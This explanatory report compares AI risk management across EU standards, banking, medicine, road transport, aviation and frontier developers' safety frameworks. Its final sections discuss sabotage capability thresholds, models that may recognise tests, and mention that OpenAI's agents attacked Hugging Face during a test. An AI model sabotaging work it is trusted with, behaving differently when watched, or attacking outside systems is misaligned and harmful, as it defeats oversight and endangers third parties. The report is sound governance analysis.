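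To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed delayed AI standards to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will leave comments on a standard that skips the vote for its next version. If prEN 18228 skips the vote, a flaw that a hospital or patient group reported in 2026 could still be in the first edition.

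### Do fundamental rights fit a scale?

The AI Act and the draft standard both apply the usual definition of risk, probability combined with severity, to fundamental rights. This definition works fairly well for injuries but raises at least two difficulties when applied to rights.

Interference with a right is often certain. If an employer's AI system reads every message staff send, nobody needs to estimate the probability that it will intrude on their privacy. Lawyers usually decide whether such an intrusion is justified by asking whether the law provides for it, whether it serves a legitimate aim, and whether it is necessary and proportionate.

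The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act. Among other changes, it bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban restricts freedom of expression. The legislators justified this restriction on the grounds that it is set out in law, leaves the essence of the freedom intact and is proportionate to its aim, not by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity.

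The other difficulty is adding up gains and harms. At the second hospital, the tool lowers the risk of serious physical harm for both men and women. But the old queue treated them alike, and women now face nearly twice the risk that men do. The men's gain can't make up for this unequal treatment. Under equality law, the outcome is likely to depend on whether the difference is necessary, and the provider will struggle to show that it is if training the tool on more images of women could remove most of it.

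Abandoning the scale entirely would also cause problems, because a hospital needs some way to treat a clerk's accidental glimpse of a patient's name as less urgent than a tool that delays care for a whole group. Courts also consider how serious an interference is, so severity applies to rights better than probability does. A sensible approach is to ask first whether the law permits the interference at all, and then use the scale to prioritize the remaining problems.

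The draft standard has an annex on rights, with parts on how their protection varies and how to set criteria for acceptable interference. The annex is "informative", meaning advisory, so a provider could comply with the standard without following it. Its inclusion suggests that the drafters knew the ordinary method needed supplementing for rights.

Measuring discrimination can require sensitive data. The hospital can't calculate miss rates by ethnic group unless it knows patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law specially protects. The amended Act lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias when that is strictly necessary. They may do so only if other data, including artificial data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

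### The first harmonised standard

A harmonised standard translates legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. CEN and CENELEC write the standard at the Commission's request. By the Commission's account, as recorded by the European Ombudsman, the Commission then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a legal presumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but without that presumption. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

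Only one harmonised standard exists for the AI Act so far, EN 18286:2026. It covers quality management, which Article 17 requires of every provider of a high-risk system. The provider needs written procedures for matters such as design, data, testing, record-keeping and incident reporting. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

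The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management under Article 17 of the EU AI Act. It doesn't cover risk management under Article 9, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says that "this standard changes everything". A provider could follow EN 18286 in full and still sell an X-ray tool whose risk is too high.

EN 18286 focuses more on the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the draft meant compliance with the whole AI Act, which is product safety law. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company the legal presumption of conformity, but the company may be able to reuse some of its work, since CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) included an annex showing how the two standards correspond.

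The other standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that the Commission first asked for them by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and that CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. The delay affects manufacturers because some product laws let them assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. When the product is a high-risk AI system, they can use that option only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, also cover all the Act's requirements for such systems, so one standard on quality management isn't enough.

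How these standards are written matters because they will largely determine what the Act means in practice. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to be more open about the process. Her concern is understandable because a hospital or patient group outside the committees has little chance to influence the drafts except during an enquiry.

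### When the duties apply

The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

As a medical device, the X-ray tool would fall under the 2028 date. If it also counts as a triage system, the 2027 date may apply, and a public hospital would have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Until its classification is clear, a cautious provider would prepare for 2027. If prEN 18228 appears on schedule, the provider would have about eight months to put it into practice.

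The Commission can also limit a provider's duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 9, where matching product law already gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects. A provider of medical software would be unwise to build two separate risk management systems before then, and Article 9 already allows it to combine them.

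The table shows what each document would demand of the X-ray tool's provider, if the provider chose or had to follow it.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What the provider would do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary guidance | Describe the tool's use, measure its misses and bias, and decide whether to go ahead | Which tests to run and how many misses to tolerate |
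| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | Manage the tool's risks to the company's objectives | Whether patient safety is one of those objectives |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard with certification | Assess the tool's effects on patients, audit its own work and correct failures | Whether the tool is safe |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Reduce risk by design as far as technically feasible, and test against thresholds set in advance | What counts as acceptable |
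| prEN 18228 | Draft | Set limits on serious harm, find and control hazards, judge the total risk and monitor use | How strict the limits are |
| EN 18286 | Voluntary harmonised standard | Keep working procedures for design, data, testing and incidents | Whether the risk from missed emergencies is low enough |

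## How do banking, medicine, road transport and aviation handle AI?

Banking, medicine, road transport and aviation had their own methods for managing risk long before the general AI standards appeared. All four have adapted those methods to models that learn from data. The adaptations work best for a model that does one task and changes only when its developer updates it.

### Banking

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much money to hold against losses and which payments look fraudulent. Many such models failed to predict the losses of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on managing these models. A bank that followed the guidance kept an inventory of its models, recording each one's purpose and who was responsible for it. It also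 had each model validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval.

The guidance also called for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who can get a model changed. They need enough knowledge to find the faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their reports.

JPMorgan Chase's 2012 trading loss shows what can happen when reviewers don't challenge a model strongly enough. The bank's investment office replaced the model that estimated how much it could lose in a day, and the new model roughly halved the estimate. Staff ran it by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided a difference by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the result half the correct size. The bank's reviewers had noticed that the manual process was prone to error, but approved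 the model under pressure from the investment office for a quick decision. The low estimate made the office's bad trades look acceptable, and those trades went on to lose about $6.2 billion.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the inventory, validation and effective challenge but is less demanding. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year. Under SR 26-2, the effort depends on how much of the bank's business relies on a model and what the model is for, so a bank may do little more than list and monitor a minor one. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use one before validation if it limits or closely monitors that use.

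Under the new guidance, the quality of validation also depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. This could spare a small bank the cost of a separate department. But reviewers may find it harder to be rigorous if they report to the same manager as the developers.

Banks don't have to follow the new guidance in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act when poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice. An examiner can therefore no longer criticize a bank just because a validation report is missing, and has to show why the omission is dangerous.

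The guidance defines model risk as the potential for bad financial consequences, so it mainly protects the bank. If a credit model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one ethnic group, the bank loses a little business, but the applicants may lose the chance to buy a home. Laws against discrimination still apply, but a bank that ranks its models only by financial importance could put this one near the bottom of its inventory.

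The main change for learned models is in how validators judge the design. Validators traditionally asked whether the economic theory behind a formula was sound. A model with millions of trained parameters may have no such theory, so the guidance allows validators, where it is more practical, to use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others.

Validators also compare predictions with what later happened. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 loans will default, and 260 do. If borrowers defaulted independently, a correct model's prediction would be within about 28 of the actual count 95% of the time, so 260 would be strong evidence that the model was wrong. But borrowers often default together in a recession, so the validator also has to find out whether the economy has changed. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The hospital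 with the X-ray tool can find cases the tool missed, because a radiologist reads the unflagged images too.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to choose their own controls for them. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, objects that bankers must now sort out many of the concerns about agents themselves. The regulators promised to ask the industry about its use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future". Almost three months later, on 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. Examiners had already started asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

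In November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its own examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is an executive order's term for everything that US law had called artificial intelligence, including ordinary fraud filters, but the framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents.

OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by what could happen if it fails, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach improves on SR 26-2, whose definition of a model excludes software that only follows fixed rules. Under that definition, the payment agent could be missing from a model inventory even though it can move customers' money.

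The examiners' questions match many of the agent failures described earlier. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down what an agent is not designed to do, which systems it can reach and when someone should suspend it. The bank may also treat broad permissions as a security weakness, and monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. These steps are optional because the framework, though it gives examiners better questions to ask, creates no new expectations for banks and no new rule for examiners to enforce.

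Singapore chose a broader approach. On 7 October 2026, its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines that cover all financial institutions. They apply to all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are also accountable for AI that other companies supply.

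The MAS guidelines aren't law either, but MAS can take poor compliance into account when it assesses how risky an institution is, whereas the US agencies have promised not to criticise poor compliance. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the guidelines take effect in October 2027 and that institutions can introduce them in phases and in proportion to their risks. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on AI agents would be useful, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

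### Medicine

Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, a standard with the same basic cycle as the one described for the X-ray tool. It differs in allowing the maker to compare the remaining risk with the medical benefit when that risk exceeds the maker's limit and no further control is practicable. A surgical laser can therefore be acceptable even though it can burn people. A companion guide from AAMI, the American association for medical device technology, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the same process and adds examples of what can go wrong, such as biased data and clinicians who trust the output too much.

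In the United States, the X-ray tool would belong to a category that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created in 2018, when it authorised software called ContaCT. The software looks for signs of a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. In a study of 300 scans, its maker compared these alerts with the usual process, in which a radiologist reads the scan and then calls the specialist. More than 95% of the software's correct alerts came sooner than the radiologist's call, by 52 minutes on average. The study is strong evidence that the software alerts specialists earlier, but it doesn't show how many patients recovered better, which also depends on how quickly the specialist answers and whether an operating room is free.

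Updates are a bigger difficulty, because a device maker normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily count as such a change, so a company that wanted to retrain every three months would spend much of its time on applications. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

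For the X-ray tool, the plan might cover retraining on images from new makes of X-ray machine. The protocol would specify the test images and set the conditions for release. The new version might have to miss no more emergencies than the old one, both overall and among women. It might also have to do at least as well as the first approved version, so that small losses can't build up over many updates. If a version passes, the provider can release it without another application. A change that let the tool classify images as normal without a radiologist's review would fall outside the plan, because it would give the tool a new intended purpose.

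The FDA approves the plan, but the provider runs the tests, and a version can pass by luck. Suppose a version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of appearing better on the test images. If the provider tries 20 such versions, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A good protocol therefore limits how often the provider can use the same test images. A hospital that buys a device with such a plan should ask to see the planned changes and the results of each update.

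The approval procedure has not kept all faulty AI devices off the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them, or about 6%, to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Many of the recalled devices had not been tested on patients before they reached the market, because the FDA's most common route to market often requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to an older one.

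A recall here can be a software correction, so 182 recalls doesn't mean that hospitals stopped using devices 182 times. Recalls, like incident reports, depend on someone noticing the fault, so the 6% isn't a failure rate. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and hospitals have reporting duties too. But if a patient with a collapsed lung dies after five hours in a queue, her doctors may never connect her death with the software that sorted the images.

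Some medical software does not go through FDA review. Epic's sepsis model, which raised many extra alerts during the pandemic, was in use at hundreds of American hospitals without FDA clearance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Results from one hospital may not apply everywhere, but buyers would have wanted to see them before relying on the alerts.

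US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device, provided that a doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so it wouldn't apply to the X-ray tool. General-purpose chat assistants aren't regulated as medical devices either, because the FDA regulates a product according to its intended use, and a company that sells an assistant for writing and research doesn't claim that it diagnoses anyone. People still describe their symptoms to these assistants, which might give a patient the same advice as an approved device without having had any of that device's testing.

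### Road transport

Carmakers use the functional safety standard ISO 26262 to deal with faults in electronics and software. For each hazardous event, engineers score how severe the injuries could be (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control (1 to 3). Adding the scores gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 leads to the strictest requirements, called ASIL D, while 9 leads to C, 8 to B and 7 to A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at high speed would score 10.

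Driverless cars fit this scheme badly. A driver can often compensate for a fault by braking, which lowers the third score. Without a driver, engineers can rarely justify a low score, so more of the car's functions end up in the strictest class. A larger problem is that the standard concerns malfunctions, but a driverless car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing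 away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. No sensor or computer had broken, so engineers analysing faults would have found little to fix.

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise because a design isn't good enough for the situations it meets. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For a known hazardous situation, such as a person crossing with a bicycle, the engineers improve the system or restrict where it drives. For unknown ones, they search through simulation and test drives until they can argue that few remain. As with any list of hazards, nobody can count what is missing, but engineers can track how often test drives turn up something new. If that rate stays high, they have a reason to delay the launch.

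Neither standard explains how to develop a learned model. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, does. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the model, specify and check the data, test the model, argue that the remaining errors are tolerable, and monitor the model on the road. The process resembles AMLAS, the York method for machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which needs less international agreement than a full standard. It sets no limit on how often a model may miss a pedestrian.

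UL 4600, an American standard, calls for a safety case from the makers of driverless vehicles. Its main contribution is a long list of topics that the safety case has to address, from unusual pedestrians to how the company handles maintenance. It also calls for an independent assessment and for measurements on the road that could show that the safety case's argument was wrong, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests. All of these standards are voluntary in the United States, where manufacturers themselves declare that their vehicles meet the federal rules, whereas Europe requires approval before sale.

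Driverless cars are easier to assess than most other AI systems because outsiders can count their crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025) covers trips that Waymo's cars made with no one at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury or death.

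The study compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. A comparison with the national average would have been less fair, because city streets have more crashes per mile. But the human group includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes, so the study doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car. The researchers worked for Waymo, but others can check much of the crash data because it comes from reports that US law requires driverless operators to file.

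These results are impressive for injuries, but the study covers too few miles to compare death rates. There are about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over the distance in the study. Even a car twice as dangerous as a human driver might cause no deaths over that distance.

A good average can also hide a specific failure. In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times, including five times after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. In December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. Nobody had been hurt, so the cases don't appear in the injury statistics, but the law is meant to protect children crossing in front of a bus. Unlike one human driver's error, a software flaw affects every car in the fleet, although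 a single update can correct it in all of them once the company has found a fix that works.

### Aviation

Aviation has the strictest software rules of the four sectors. Engineers assign aircraft software to one of five levels according to the worst effect of a failure, from A, where it could cause a fatal crash, to E, where it would not affect safety. The industry standard DO-178C sets objectives for how engineers develop the software, with 71 at level A and none at level E. Regulators rely on a disciplined development process because testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion flight hours.

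The process requires engineers to trace every requirement to particular lines of code and to tests, and every line of code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code that no requirement explains. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the software lowers the landing gear if the pilot has pulled the lever and the speed is low enough. Engineers have to test what happens when only the lever changes and when only the speed does.

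Neither check works for a trained network, such as one that finds the runway in a camera image. The network's code is a short set of instructions for multiplying and adding, and a single image can run all of it. A test can therefore reach complete coverage without showing how the network handles fog. The network's behaviour depends on its trained numbers, and each number affects the answer for many images. Engineers therefore cannot identify which numbers meet the requirement "find the runway in light rain", or delete those that serve no requirement.

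Engineers have had more success with small networks whose task they could specify exactly. ACAS Xu tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. It was designed around a table with the right advice for each situation, but the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a mathematical method to check the networks' answers across whole ranges of situations, which no number of individual tests can do. They proved several safety properties and found a situation in which one network gave advice it should not have.

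Some of these proofs took more than a day of computing, although each network had only five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. Size is not the only difficulty, because a proof also needs a specification to check the network against. The researchers could use the table, but nobody has a specification for what a runway looks like in an image.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants to add what it calls learning assurance. Developers first define the conditions in which the network will work, such as the weather, the light and the types of runway. They trace the requirements to the data instead of to lines of code, and show that the data covers those conditions. Then they train the network, verify it on separate data, and check it again after installing it on the aircraft's computer, because converting it to run there can change its outputs. Learning assurance is a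 reasonable but weaker substitute for tracing requirements to code, because an engineer can show that the data includes, say, 5,000 examples of runways in rain, but not that the network learned the right patterns from them.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal builds on guidance from 2024 that distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and AI that acts largely by itself. The guidance covers only the first two. It also excludes systems that keep learning in flight, because their software would no longer exactly match the version EASA approved. EASA intends much of the technical detail to come from a joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing. The standard was still a draft when EASA made its proposal, and manufacturers need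 both documents before they can plan with confidence.

### What the four industries share

All four industries limit what a system may be used for, have someone other than the developer review it, collect reports of failures, and can take a dangerous product out of use. They do so to very different degrees, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | Where it is strong | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded use | An aircraft may fly only within approved limits | US banks have only non-binding guidance on using a model for a new purpose |
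| Independent review | Aviation regulators approve a design before passengers fly | US carmakers declare their own compliance |
| Mandatory reporting | Driverless operators and device makers must report serious cases | SR 26-2 creates no duty to report a faulty model |
| Power to withdraw | Regulators can ground every aircraft of one type | Examiners must first show a breach of law or an unsafe practice |

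The power to withdraw a product helps only if someone uses it in time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that the type could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix it, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after a second one crashed in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. The software at fault was conventional, not AI, and relied on a single sensor. Independent review had also been weak, because the regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's employees.

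General-purpose AI most clearly lacks bounded use, and has the other safeguards in part. Under the EU AI Act, for example, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, and the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Independent review before release is less established and depends largely on what developers agree to.

The missing boundary makes the other safeguards less effective. A reviewer of the X-ray tool knows which patients and machines to test, while a reviewer of a chat assistant has to guess what millions of people will ask. Reports are harder to interpret because a user who acted on bad medical advice may have used the assistant in a way its developer never intended, and it is unclear whether that counts as a fault. Withdrawal is also more disruptive. The second hospital can go back within minutes to reading images in order of arrival,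 but a regulator that withdraws a general-purpose model also stops every product built on it, including those that work safely. That disruption gives the regulator a reason to wait, as the aviation regulator did in 2018.

A narrow product built on a general-purpose model, such as a hospital's agent for drafting discharge letters, has a more clearly defined use than the model itself, but an update to the model can make the hospital's tests out of date. An FDA change control plan would require tests before such an update, but it binds only a company whose product the FDA regulates as a medical device, and software that only drafts letters may not be one.

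## Do the developers of the most capable models manage risk this way?

They do so only in part. The provider of an X-ray tool starts from the ways a known use could hurt people, but the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, can't list the uses, so they start from the model. They choose a few catastrophes, such as a biological attack, and decide in advance which capabilities would let a model contribute to one. If tests show that a new model has those capabilities, the developer must add stronger safeguards. Companies publish these plans as frontier safety frameworks. Most appeared after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and at first no law required them.

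### Capability thresholds

Anthropic first published its framework in September 2023. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four thresholds.

| What a model could do | What Anthropic plans to do about it |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Block dangerous requests, protect the model from theft, and pay people who find ways past the safeguards |
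| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection |
| Sabotage important work, because people rely on it heavily and give it wide access | Report what its models can do, how it monitors them and how large the risk is |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, above all on AI | Log and analyse all critical AI development, and attempt unusually ambitious security research |

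The research threshold is the most precisely defined. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, fitting two years of progress into one, and automated research is a likely reason. For example, if more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective.

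Even a precise definition can be hard to test. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force. But Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Despite its decision, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. That was sensible, because a company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold should prepare for the possibility that it has.

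Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They inform the board and a separate trust that oversees the company. The board and the trust have to approve a decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers.

Other developers use similar steps with different names. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) has two capability levels. A model with "high" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one.

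### A capability is not a risk

Touzet and colleagues object that capability scores are only an input to a risk estimate. Suppose ten groups a year attempt a type of attack, each with a 1% chance of success. On average, one attack succeeds every ten years. If a model raises each group's chance to 3%, one succeeds about every three years. If safeguards keep nine of the ten groups from getting the model's help, one succeeds about every eight years. If only one group a year makes an attempt, and it has the model's help, one succeeds about every 33 years. The model would get the same score on a capability test in all three cases.

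The advantage of the threshold method is that a developer can apply it before anyone is hurt and without knowing any of those numbers. But it doesn't show how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place, or whether that danger is acceptable.

Anthropic now tries to fill this gap by publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that known flaws in their goals and behaviour are likely to do little harm. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. One section contains a review of the assessment written by Claude, which can't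 count as an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

The rewrite that introduced these reports also removed the policy's firmest promise, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to doing the latter by itself. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

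That may well be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if all of them do, none of them will stop. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic still promises that, if it clearly leads its competitors, it will delay a model that crosses the research threshold until it has a strong argument that the model is safe. Companies can also delay releases without having promised to. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

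### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the relevant passage, gave their reasons and suggested an improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

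| Dimension | What a good framework would contain | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | A search for known and unknown risks, and how each could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on risk, and measurable thresholds based on it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards chosen in advance, with checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
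| Risk governance | Clear decision-makers, independent oversight and openness | 20% | 75% |

The last column uses the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the existing practices behind those scores would score 54% overall, three times the median.

The most common gaps are in basic parts of the usual risk management cycle. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that aren't already on their lists. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. For loss of control over AI, most described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Many also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, which commits them to almost nothing. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

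These scores measure companies' written commitments, not what they do. A developer could score well while ignoring its own framework, and would score badly if it tested its models thoroughly but didn't describe the tests. The researchers all worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of risk management, and they based the criteria on an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also took part in the evaluation. A low total therefore partly reflects disagreement with SaferAI about what a framework should contain. The individual gaps are better evidence than the totals, since anyone can check them against the documents.

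The evaluation also came out before Anthropic's rewrite. The new version would probably gain points for reporting the remaining risk and lose some for dropping the promise to pause.

### Lessons from nuclear power and aviation

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom are also at SaferAI, describe how AI could borrow more from older industries. Developers would model the whole path from an AI system's abilities to the harm they could cause, independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the result with a limit set in advance. The limit would come from outside the company, as Özcan found it commonly does in nuclear energy and aviation.

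An explicit limit on risk can be useful even when nobody can measure the risk well. Stelling and colleagues point out that without one, a company defines acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders then have trouble challenging the accepted level or noticing when it rises.

There are four main objections to copying these industries. The first is that the industries learned much of what they know from accidents. AI has no comparable record, and the first catastrophe could be too large or too permanent to serve as a lesson.

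AI also changes faster than nuclear technology, where engineers can use decades of data on how often a type of valve sticks. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and it says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Deliberate misuse is another difficulty because attackers, unlike worn valves, learn from failed attempts. Aviation also faces hijackers, but the failure rates engineers calculate for aircraft parts don't include hijackings.

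Finally, a model can cause harm while it is still inside the company developing it. An airliner endangers passengers only once it carries them, so a regulator can approve it shortly before then. But developers give new models access to their own code and computers before release, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Approval at release would have come too late to prevent that attack.

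These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe, but weaker reasons to reject the rest of the older methods. The danger inside the company is a reason to start controls earlier, as nuclear regulators already do by requiring approval before an operator builds a reactor or loads fuel. A company can also set up an internal audit or decide who can veto a release without a record of past accidents. The typical framework falls furthest behind the best existing practice in governance, which needs no new science. Stelling and colleagues use several of the same facts to argue for more preparation, because a company has to act before the first accident if it can't risk learning from one.

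### What the law requires

California made frameworks compulsory in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's AI policy archive as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework, follow it, and justify any important change within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

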